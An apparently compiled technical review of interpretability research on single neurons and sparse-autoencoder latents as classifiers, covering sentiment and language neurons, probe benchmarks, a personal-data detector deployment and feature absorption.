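Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on 82 million Amazon reviews. The model was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer. An LSTM reads text step by step and updates a fixed-length list of numbers at each step. This one read one byte at a time (in English text, usually one character) and kept 4,096 numbers, or units. The researchers used the units' values at the end of each review as that review's activation.

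OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes a single unit that predicts sentiment, which Radford and colleagues found without looking for it. They had fitted a linear probe with an L1 penalty to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. They were surprised by how few units the probe used, and found that one of them was highly predictive by itself. Its values on IMDB film reviews had two peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative reviews. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a linear probe on all 4,096 units and 91.87% for a strong earlier classifier based on words and short phrases. Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit held almost all the information the model retained about sentiment.

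They also intervened on the unit by fixing its value while the model generated text. The model wrote positive reviews when the value was 1 and negative reviews when it was −1, though some of the negative ones contained positive sentences. They published samples but no success rate, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

The conclusion about "almost everything" was too strong, because the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% shows only that the other units add little once the sentiment neuron is available. They could still contain the same information. *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) tested this by fitting linear probes to the same model with and without the neuron. The table shows the probes' accuracy on four collections of reviews.

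| Units available to the probe | Stanford film-review sentences | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 4,096 | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Removing the neuron lowered the probe's score by at most 0.7 points. Donnelly and Roegiest also fitted 1,000 probes to random sets of 100 units, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. Information about sentiment was therefore spread widely through the model. It is still unusual for a single unit to nearly match 100 others, although a few other units performed almost as well as the sentiment neuron. When they trained the model again from scratch, they found another strong sentiment neuron, with the sign reversed, so the first was not a fluke of one training run.

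These deletions removed the neuron only from the probe's inputs. They show that the neuron's information is redundant, but not what the model would write without it, so they don't contradict the neuron's effect on generated text.

A further test showed that the classification depended heavily on the last few words, which accuracy on ordinary reviews had not revealed. When Donnelly and Roegiest added one positive word to the end of every Stanford test sentence, the accuracy of the probe on all units fell from 91.8% to 52.2%, close to chance. On the longer IMDB reviews, its accuracy was still 91.2% with one added word but fell to 50.3% with ten. Probes on each unit's average over the whole text stayed near 90% in both cases, though they were less accurate on short texts to begin with.

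In transformers, later work on sentiment looked for a direction instead of a unit. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) clustered residual-stream activations for 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into two groups and used the direction from one group's centre to the other's. In GPT-2 small, a threshold test on this direction works at the extremes. Tokens in the top and bottom 0.1% matched GPT-4's sentiment labels more than 90% of the time, while tokens in the middle were mostly neutral. Removing the direction from every token cut accuracy at classifying the Stanford sentences from 100% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing it only at commas cut accuracy to 82%, so the model had gathered part of a passage's sentiment at its punctuation. The 2017 unit's value had also changed a lot at the ends of sentences and phrases.

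The LSTM may have had a sentiment unit because its architecture differs from a transformer's. Radford and colleagues suggested that the LSTM's gates, which act on each unit separately, could make a concept more likely to align with a single unit. A transformer's residual stream has no such operation.

### Neurons for languages and compound words

The sentiment neuron was a chance discovery involving a single property. Gurnee and colleagues searched the Pythia models systematically for properties in ten groups, including natural and programming languages, grammar, compound words and facts about people. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 neurons.

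"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" used European Parliament proceedings in nine languages and found a neuron that was active almost only on French text. The paper warns that the probes may have picked up a style or topic, because all the texts were parliamentary proceedings. The neuron also fires on French names in other languages, which gives a better idea of what it tracks. A neuron for the programming language Go fires on the word "return", which many programming languages share, only when the surrounding code is in Go. Both neurons seem to help the model tell apart contexts in which the same token has different meanings.

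To check this, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the neurons by setting them to zero on every token. In the smallest model, ablating the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% and left the loss on other languages nearly unchanged. In the largest model, which has about 43 times as many neurons, ablating one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, a fortieth as much. Other neurons track a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person is alive, and ablating these one at a time had very little effect on the model's ability to classify people by these facts. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the model may have computed it in an earlier layer.

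In the early layers, some clean splits were misleading. For each of 21 compound words, many single neurons almost perfectly separated the compound from texts with only one of its two words. But on a wider sample of text, the same neurons fired on many different unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" among many other things. On 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on pieces of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a researcher who read only the strongest examples would also have misjudged what the neuron responds to.

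Groups of these neurons were much more specific. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the sum of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase in the sample, because the other phrases that trigger one of the three rarely trigger the other two. A tree that requires all three neurons to pass a cut-off could separate the phrase for the same reason. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the result as superposition. They also found that neurons in the first quarter of the layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative constants, which small theoretical models of superposition predict, though this pattern could have other causes.

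### Depth, scale and the fit between labels and neurons

Dedicated neurons for a text's language or source appeared mostly in the middle layers. To see how model size affects concentration, Gurnee and colleagues reduced $k$ step by step from 256 to 1. On average, larger models concentrated a property in fewer neurons. Programming languages and facts about people followed this pattern, but parts of speech and compound words changed little with size. Some of the simplest properties of the text were most concentrated in the smallest models.

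The researchers suggest that larger models can split one broad property among several more specific neurons. For example, a small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large model may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet. A threshold test for capitals on a single neuron would then score lower on the large model, even though that model represents the property in more detail. A tree could recover the broad property by giving a positive result if any of the specific neurons fires.

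No single neuron had to represent all athletes either, because there were neurons for particular sports. The researchers computed each neuron's average value on every token in the vocabulary and found that most of the sport neurons responded to anything about their sport, including the names of its athletes. The apparent ice hockey neuron, however, seemed to respond to Canada.

A very good score can hide such a mismatch. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations and section headings for the rest. The headings barely lowered the score because they are so rare among randomly chosen non-title tokens.

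All seven models came from the Pythia family and had the same training data, and the researchers tailored much of the checking to each property by hand. The study is therefore good evidence that such neurons exist in Pythia, but weaker evidence about what share of properties have one.

### A German neuron during training

A clean split can also appear before the model makes much use of it. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, followed German-detecting neurons through the training of the smallest Pythia model. At successive checkpoints (saved stages of training), they fitted a threshold test to each neuron's values on German and English text. The best neuron, in layer 3, reached an F1 of 0.97. Fixing its value at its average for English text raised the fully trained model's loss on German text by more than 10%.

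The neuron already had an F1 of 0.9 at checkpoint 13. At checkpoint 20, ablating it raised the loss by only 0.4%, and the effect grew gradually over the rest of training. Part of the effect is direct, because the neuron raises the probability of common German tokens. Another part is indirect, through neurons in later layers that complete common three-token German sequences. The model had learned these sequences early, without relying on the German neuron. By the end of training, ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on them, though Quirke and colleagues had selected sequences for which the neuron mattered.

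At some point in training, 229 neurons reached an F1 of at least 0.85. Many that did so early fell below that score within a few checkpoints, and ablating most of the 229 had no noticeable effect on the loss. Ablating the neuron with the highest F1 had the largest effect, so the probe was useful for choosing which neurons to examine, but a high F1 alone was poor evidence that the model used a neuron.

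### Small trees for harmful biology prompts

Decision trees on SAE latents can combine several units and still produce a short rule. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues compared such trees with linear probes for detecting harmful prompts about biological weapons. They describe the work as preliminary.

They used the middle layer of the residual stream in two models, a small 18-layer transformer and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAE for Sonnet had a million latents. They trained the SAEs with extra synthetic biology text, which improved the latent-based probes on every test set except the one they call "human". Their choice of SAE training data therefore adapted the latents to the task before they fitted any probe.

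Bricken and colleagues found that trees of depth five had a lower AUC than linear probes. Trees on latents did better than trees on raw activations, as one would expect if single latents correspond more closely to concepts. They also illustrated a tree of depth two with three latents, one for dangerous pathogens and two for ways of handling them. Its thresholds were all close to zero, so each split only tested whether a latent had fired, which makes the rule easy to follow. They recommend trees like this where understanding the classifier matters more than its performance.

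The linear probes on latents had their one notable success on prompts translated into other languages or re-encoded, for instance in base64 (which makes text look like random characters). There they had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for linear probes on raw activations. The gap was smaller on the original prompts. On the "human" test set, probes on raw activations did slightly better. Kantamneni and colleagues later found no general advantage for latents across 113 datasets.

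Examining the linear probe on latents also exposed a confound. One latent, whose large negative weight made it count as evidence that a prompt was harmless, fired on instructions for academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. Bricken and colleagues found that it fired on 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and that a strong majority of those prompts were harmless. The probe had learned a real correlation in the data, but academic formatting has little to do with whether a request is dangerous.

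Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because several of the test sets had the same correlation. When the researchers removed the latent and refitted the probe, performance fell on those sets and did not change on the "human" set. The correlation misled classifiers on raw activations as well as those on latents. The confound therefore came from the dataset, and the advantage of using latents was that they made it visible. The illustrated tree would not have revealed it, since none of its three latents concerns formatting.

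The same kind of reading can raise doubts about single latents. Kantamneni and colleagues took the latent that made the best one-coordinate probe for each of their datasets and had GPT-4o describe what it responds to. Some descriptions fitted the task well. For example, the best latent for deciding whether a historical figure was male responded to references to women, so a low value meant "male". Other latents appeared unrelated to their dataset's subject.

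### How typical these units are

The case studies show that some neurons and latents respond to a recognisable property, and that the model's output sometimes depends on them. They can't show how common such units are, because researchers picked the units for their clean splits. Estimating how common they are requires a sample chosen in some other way.

One approach is to look for neurons that reappear when a model is retrained from a different random starting point. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) recorded neuron activations in five such models on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four. They averaged these four correlations and subtracted a baseline from the same search on random mixtures of neurons. The difference was above 0.5 for only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons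 (about 1.3%) in GPT-2 medium, and for about 4% of neurons in GPT-2 small.

These "universal" neurons usually had clear interpretations. Their values before the nonlinear function were mostly negative, with rare large positive ones, so they had a natural cut-off. The values of the other neurons were typically close to a bell curve, which has no natural cut-off. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training, and that ablating them significantly increased the loss.

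The share of universal neurons is not a count of all readable ones, because the limit of 0.5 is arbitrary and a neuron can have a clear role without a close counterpart in another model. Cammarata's much higher estimate for Qwen3-32B doesn't contradict this figure, since it concerns a different property, whether a neuron has one main role, in a much larger model.

Starting from something the model does is another way to avoid selecting for clean splits. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to match a verb to its subject, as in "the parents are". About 200 were enough, counting a neuron separately at each token position. Fixing all other neurons at their average values left the model's preference for the correct verb form nearly intact, while fixing only these 200 nearly eliminated it. A threshold test on the best single neuron would capture only a small part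 of this computation, even though the grammatical rule is simple.

The results of different case studies are also hard to compare, because each depends on the texts that its researchers chose. An F1 for German against English, for instance, is not on the same scale as one for French against eight other languages. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, proposes a standard way to measure neurons and applies it to Python code in the model OpenCoder-1.5B. The method generates programs whose other properties, such as length and variable names, occur at the rates found in a large collection of real code. It then expresses a neuron's value $x$ in units of its usual variation,

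$$z = \frac{x - \mu_0}{\sigma_0} ,$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on ordinary code at the same kind of position. For a construct such as the "for" loop, a neuron's score is its average $z$ on real loops minus its average $z$ where the word "for" appears in some other way, such as in a comment. A score of 2 means that the neuron responds to the loop by two standard deviations more than to the word alone. Wilam generates the whole set of programs twice, and the distance between the two sets of scores gives a unit of noise for judging any difference between constructs or training stages.

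## Comparisons with other probes across many datasets and in working systems

Researchers run several kinds of probe on the same large collection of datasets to find out which works best in general. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly on the model Gemma-2-9B, to test whether adding probes on SAE latents to a set of ordinary probes improves results. They expected a gain when the data were scarce or faulty, because if single latents correspond to concepts, a probe needs only a few of them and is less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training texts.

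### SAE probes against five baselines

The tasks vary a lot in difficulty. In some, the probe must detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room" or whether a historical figure was a politician. In others, it must decide whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The probes used the last token's activation at layer 20, where ordinary probes did best.

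Kantamneni and colleagues fitted five baselines to the raw activations:

- a linear probe, with a penalty on large weights;
- a linear probe on up to 100 directions along which the activations vary most;
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text by its most similar training texts;
- boosted decision trees (XGBoost), which add up 50 to 250 trees of depth two to five, each correcting the errors of the ones before;
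- a small neural network.

The plain linear probe most often had the highest AUC. Boosted trees were at a disadvantage because they split on residual-stream coordinates, whose axes are arbitrary. The SAE probes were all linear and used 16 or 128 preselected latents. The researchers fitted no trees to latents, so their results are only indirect evidence about small trees like the ones for harmful biology prompts.

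They scored the comparison with a rule they call the "quiver of arrows". Given a set of methods $P$, a researcher picks the one with the highest AUC on validation texts and records its AUC on the test texts, $\mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}(P)$. The value of a set $S$ of SAE probes is then

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}(P \cup S) - \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}(P).$$

If SAE probes have a real advantage that shows on the validation texts, $\Delta$ is positive. The rule prevents the common mistake of trying many SAE probes and reporting the one that did best on the test texts. It has a small bias against SAEs, because each extra probe is another chance for a lucky validation score. The comparison also has a small bias in their favour, because Kantamneni and colleagues chose the SAEs partly by average test scores. When they skipped the rule and compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline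 directly, the SAE probe still did worse.

With up to 1,024 training texts and balanced classes, the rule picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC fell slightly. The researchers then tested harder conditions.

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | Quiver | No gain from SAE probes |
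| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive texts | Quiver | No gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against the linear probe | No gain |
| Shifted data | 8 tasks with altered test texts | One SAE probe against the linear probe | SAE probe often worse |

The quiver rule needs validation texts that resemble the test texts. Flipped labels and shifted data break that condition, so the researchers compared two fixed probes in those cases instead. They shifted the data by, for example, translating sentences or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

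They repeated the tests, except those on shifted data, on Llama-3.1-8B and again found no overall advantage. They also tried eight SAE designs on a smaller Gemma model. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

These results don't show that SAE latents are meaningless, because a linear probe can use any direction in the activations, including a latent's, and so doesn't need the SAE to find a concept. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. On almost every dataset, AUC kept rising as they allowed the probe more latents, so the best single latent usually left out some of the available information.

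### How pooling changed the result

Bricken and colleagues reported a modest advantage for latents on some of their test sets, using each latent's maximum over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to reproduce this on 60 of their datasets with 128 latents per probe. Their SAE probes beat last-token baselines much more often when they used the maximum than when they used only the last token, but the baselines used only one token's activation in both cases.

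A baseline can also draw on every token. Bricken and colleagues had taken the maximum of each raw coordinate, which works poorly because a residual-stream coordinate usually mixes many concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues used attention pooling instead:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}} .$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The learned vector $q$ determines each token's weight $a_t$, and the learned vector $v$ determines what the probe detects at that token. If a long message has an insult in the middle, the weights can concentrate on the insult.

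| SAE probe | Baseline | SAE win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, chosen by validation | Last token or attention pooling, chosen by validation | 8.7% |

Letting the baseline use all the tokens removed more than half of the SAE probes' wins. None of the three win rates corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 60 datasets, but all of them match counts out of 46 (one, nine and four wins), so different results on a few datasets would change them noticeably.

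### What the best single latents detected

For the "living room" task, one latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English test sentences and 0.64 on their French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and didn't fire on the French one at all. The threshold test was almost perfect on English because the latent detected the English phrase, so a language model's description of the latent as responding to "mentions of living rooms or parlors" was too broad.

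The probe for this task used eight latents, and the one with the highest AUC on the French sentences, 0.65, is described as responding to laboratory equipment. Either that description is wrong or the French test set has a quirk. The researchers also had a model rank each probe's latents by relevance, then dropped the ones that seemed irrelevant. This raised AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the three tasks they tried, much less than the shift had lowered it. Irrelevant latents were therefore only a small part of the problem, and the relevant ones did not generalize to the new texts.

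Another latent distinguished text written by ChatGPT from human text with an AUC of 0.82. It fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The probe used only the last token, and in this dataset ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space. The researchers had to look at where the latent fired to discover this, because GPT-4o's description of it, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", would not have revealed it.

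Several other clean splits had similar explanations. One latent reached an AUC of at least 0.988 on four tasks, three of them about news articles, apparently by tracking text length. Another identified questions about causes with an AUC of 0.947 and responded to questions beginning with "Why?". These latents may track length and question words quite accurately, but naming them after the dataset's label would be a mistake.

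The third case concerned CoLA, a well-known set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text had an AUC of only 0.76. Kantamneni and colleagues read the sentences on which it fired despite a "grammatical" label, and many looked ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco". They had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote contradicted CoLA's label for 25% of them. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of the 25% may be the language models' mistakes.

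The single latent, a probe on 128 latents and an ordinary linear probe agreed with the majority vote about equally often overall. On the disputed sentences alone, the single latent did best and the linear probe worst. This may be a real advantage, because a threshold on one latent has little capacity to learn wrong labels. But with two possible labels, a classifier must contradict CoLA to get a disputed sentence right, so any classifier that fits CoLA loosely scores better there. Since overall accuracy was about equal, the latent must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. The latent may also respond to odd wording as well as to errors, since one of the five sentences on which it fired most strongly ends "and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual but correct English.

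Both dataset faults could also be found with ordinary probes. Most of the sentences where the linear probe's confident predictions differed most from CoLA's labels were mislabelled. When the researchers ran the linear probe for detecting ChatGPT's writing on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Latents still have a practical advantage, since descriptions and example texts for many of them are already online, and a probe on several latents can be examined one latent at a time.

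### Binarised latents and a weaker baseline

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, by Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, reached a more favourable conclusion about latents. The study used three Gemma 2 models and tasks such as detecting toxic messages and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The researchers summed each latent's activations over a text's tokens, binarised the sum with a cut-off of 1, and fitted a linear probe to the full set of up to 131,000 latents. Each input to this probe is a threshold test, but the complete rule has too many inputs for anyone to read. Because the cut-off applies to a sum, a latent can also pass by firing weakly on many tokens, so the result depends on the text's length.

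At detecting toxicity in several languages, these probes had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for linear probes on raw activations. Probes on 10 to 50 latents, chosen by difference in class means, scored 0.75 to 0.80. When the researchers trained probes on one language and tested them on another, those using the full set of latents had the highest peak scores, but those using the small sets had a higher average.

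The baseline on raw activations used only the last token, while the latents came from the whole text. The second row of the win-rate table has the same mismatch, and the SAE probes' advantage there shrank once the baseline could also use every token. The other baseline, TF-IDF, covers the whole text but only counts words, giving more weight to rare ones.

Pooling is not the only possible explanation for the disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that Kantamneni and colleagues also tested pooling, and that the two studies differ in the latents they selected, how they combined tokens, and their classifiers and baselines. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found that binarising made their pooled probes worse, but they binarised a maximum over tokens and kept only 128 latents. Nobody has yet settled the question by running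 an attention-pooled baseline on Gallifant and colleagues' tasks. In a later comparison on eight text-classification datasets, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that probes on SAE latents at best matched probes on raw activations.

Gallifant and colleagues tried to predict whether the 9-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Gemma model would answer a question correctly, using latents recorded while a model read the question. F1 was above 0.8 when the question came with the right background text. Latents from the 2-billion-parameter model predicted the larger model's success about as well as the larger model's own latents, and sometimes better. The small model's activations can't contain anything the large model computed, so the probe was probably using properties of the question that both models represent, such as its difficulty. Gallifant and colleagues see this as promising for monitoring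 large models with small ones, and it may be, but it also means that the score is weak evidence about the larger model's inner workings.

### How reliable the benchmark is

The 113 tasks have since become part of SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested how reliable SAEBench's scores are. Chanin ran the tasks five times with different random seeds on the same SAE, which has about 65,000 latents and is for Gemma-2-2b, a smaller model than the one in the original study. The table also includes SAEBench's older probing test, which uses only five datasets.

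| Test | Latents in probe | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 datasets | 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 113 datasets | 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 5 datasets | 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| 5 datasets | 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

The last column shows how far apart two single-run scores must be before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. For a standard deviation $s$ from five runs, the limit is

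$$2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s,$$

where 2.776 comes from the t-distribution for 95% confidence and $\sqrt{2}$ allows for noise in both scores.

A single latent's average accuracy of 76% is well above guessing but far from the near-perfect splits in published examples. Using five latents adds less than 4 points on the 113 datasets but 13 points on the five older datasets. The apparent benefit of extra latents therefore depends heavily on which tasks a benchmark includes.

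A benchmark with low noise between runs can still fail to rank similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design three times each. The 113-task benchmark detected a small real difference between variants when probes used one or five latents. With 16 latents, a different variant scored best in each of the three sets of training runs.

A score could also be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Checking for this requires activations whose true features are known, which no real language model provides. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore generates artificial ones.

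1. It fixes 16,384 random directions $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions. Each direction is a feature, so superposition is built in.
2. For each sample, it draws which features are present, about 34 on average. A few are common and most are rare. Many sit in hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can occur only together with "dog", and never together with another breed.
3. It draws a strength $c_i$ for each feature that is present and adds everything up with a constant vector $b$:

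$$a = b + \sum_i c_i d_i .$$

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on these activations without giving them the directions. They matched each latent to its most similar feature and measured how well the latent's firing predicted that feature's presence, which is a threshold test with the SAE's own cut-off. The best SAE design had an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the true labels had an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Letting more latents fire per sample raised the SAEs' recall but lowered their precision.

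In this artificial setting, features are directions, as SAEs assume, so the errors can't be due to a model that represents concepts in some more complicated way. They arise partly because the SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, which makes them more likely to mix several features in one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose that ratio because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents. Supervised probes won in this setting even though the features the SAEs were meant to recover existed, so the SAEs' losses to linear probes in the comparison on 113 tasks are not evidence that the model lacks such features.

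Chanin then used the artificial data to check the probing test. For 35 SAEs of five designs, he measured how closely the latents' directions matched the true ones. SAEs with better matches tended to get higher probing scores. For single features and single latents, the rank correlation was 0.70. For features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, it was close to zero, as expected.

The probing test barely distinguished the SAEs, because almost all of them scored near the maximum. With 16 latents, probes on almost every SAE detected a single feature with more than 99% accuracy, although the average match with the true directions was only 0.56 to 0.79. A probe on a few latents can therefore be nearly perfect even when the latents match the true features rather loosely. It is unknown whether this holds in real language models, because the generator's hierarchies and frequencies are guesses about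 real features.

### A detector of personal data

A company that needs a detector cares about accuracy, speed and cost on its own data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector built for the Japanese technology company Rakuten, which wanted to remove personal data from users' messages to its AI agents before processing them further. The detector labels every token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Missing personal data was the most serious error, so the developers prioritized recall.

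A copy of Llama 3.1 8B processes each message alongside the main model. An SAE encodes the layer 12 activations as 32,768 latents, and a random forest uses these latents to classify each token. The forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each fitted to a random part of the data. It is the most similar to a shallow tree among these systems, but it can't be read as a single rule.

The developers trained the SAE on ordinary web text. For privacy reasons, they trained the probes on invented messages and tested them on real ones. The probes on SAE latents lost less accuracy on the real messages than the probes on raw activations, including attention-pooled ones. The detector's F1 was 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same Llama model to find personal data. Larger models did about as well as the detector when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost roughly 10 times as much and Claude Opus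 4.1 roughly 500 times as much.

The gap between 51% and 96% is weaker evidence about what the model represents internally than it may seem, because the detector learned from labelled examples. Goodfire and Rakuten also trained DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, directly on the task. DeBERTa matched the detector when an answer had to mark the personal data exactly, and beat it when marking at least half was enough. A small trained model can therefore do the task from the text alone, and Llama need not have any special internal representation of personal data.

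The advantage over raw activations contradicts most earlier work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025) that linear probes on raw activations detect harmful intent almost perfectly, even on new kinds of data, while SAE probes generalised less well. Goodfire offers several possible reasons for the difference. The shift from invented to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies. The SAE was smaller relative to the model than most, so it may have divided concepts less finely. The task was to label tokens, whereas earlier studies labelled whole texts. Many of the messages were also in Japanese, and the latents had no advantage in tests on invented messages in English alone.

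The developers also mislabeled some of the personal data in the training set, which is one of the conditions in which Kantamneni and colleagues had found no gain. Probes on latents generally performed better than probes on raw activations at the noise levels they tried, even in English. This makes it less likely that Japanese explains the whole difference, but the evidence comes from one task and one company's data.

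Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in these results, and its staff wrote the report with staff from Rakuten. Goodfire's promotional page for the project gives the saving as 15 to 500 times, while the report gives 10 to 500. The page also advertises $59 million from investors including Menlo, Lightspeed and Anthropic. The report includes the unfavourable comparison with DeBERTa, which makes the rest more credible. It also states that the detector's latents are very interpretable, but gives no results to support this. The deployment therefore supports a claim about performance on unfamiliar data, but does not show what the latents respond to.

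Goodfire's staff have since described more mixed results. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a February 2026 podcast with Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of the company, list personal data among the detection tasks where latents sometimes do worse than raw activations. They also describe the Rakuten system as in production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which is about detecting misuse of Google's models, mentions SAEs alongside attention pooling and moving averages as ways to improve on a plain linear probe.

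## What a single latent's threshold misses

In SAEBench's version of the 113 tasks, probes on a single latent were only about 76% accurate. Some of the errors come from the way SAEs divide concepts among latents. SAE training rewards both accurate reconstruction and few active latents, and neither goal requires a latent to fire on every example of the concept it is named after.

### Splitting and absorption

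A larger SAE often replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. A latent for mathematics might be replaced by latents for algebra and geometry, for example. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a split in an SAE with about 16,000 latents for the model Gemma-2-2B. One latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". A threshold test on one latent misses the tokens that the other fires on, but a probe that uses both recovers the letter. Splits like this cause little confusion, because both latents are easy to recognise.

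In feature absorption, which is harder to notice, a general latent fails to fire on some examples of its concept, and a more specific latent fires instead. Chanin and colleagues studied it using spelling, where the correct label is always clear.

1. They gave the model a few lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word's token.
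2. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens.
3. In each SAE, they picked the latent whose encoder weights pointed most nearly in the same direction as the probe's weights. Choosing the latent by its score as a one-latent probe gave similar results.
4. They compared the latents and the probes on the other 20% of the tokens.

No SAE's latents matched the linear probes. The letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and the reverse in SAEs with many.

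Latent 6510 in layer 3 looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it didn't fire on the token "short", although the linear probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on forms of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

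Ablations confirmed this. Chanin and colleagues measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. On "short", ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference far more than ablating any other latent. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore had information about the letter S for "short", as it did for other words, but the SAE had put it in a different latent.

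The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose that every S word adds a direction $f_1$ to the activation and that "short" also adds $f_2$, where both have length one and are perpendicular. An SAE could use one latent for each direction, and both would then fire on "short". Chanin and colleagues consider a family of alternatives, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot x\big), \quad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_2 \cdot x), \quad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1 .$$

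On "short", where $x = f_1 + f_2$, the general latent $z_1$ has the value $1-\delta$ and the specific latent $z_2$ has the value 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$, which is perfect for every $\delta$. The average sum of the two latents, which the penalty is proportional to, is

$$p_{\text{short}}(2-\delta) + p_{\text{other S}} .$$

The sum is smallest at $\delta = 1$, where the general latent doesn't fire on "short" at all. If 25% of tokens start with S and a fifth of those are "short", the sum falls from 0.30 to 0.25. (Many SAEs keep each $d_i$ at length one. The two latents' total on "short" then falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1, so absorption still lowers the sum.) Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned this solution. When the features occurred independently, it learned one latent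 per feature.

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that the linear probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fired. They counted a token as absorbed if ablating one other latent had by far the largest effect and that latent's direction was somewhat similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe detected correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. They consider their measure an underestimate because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent fires weakly.

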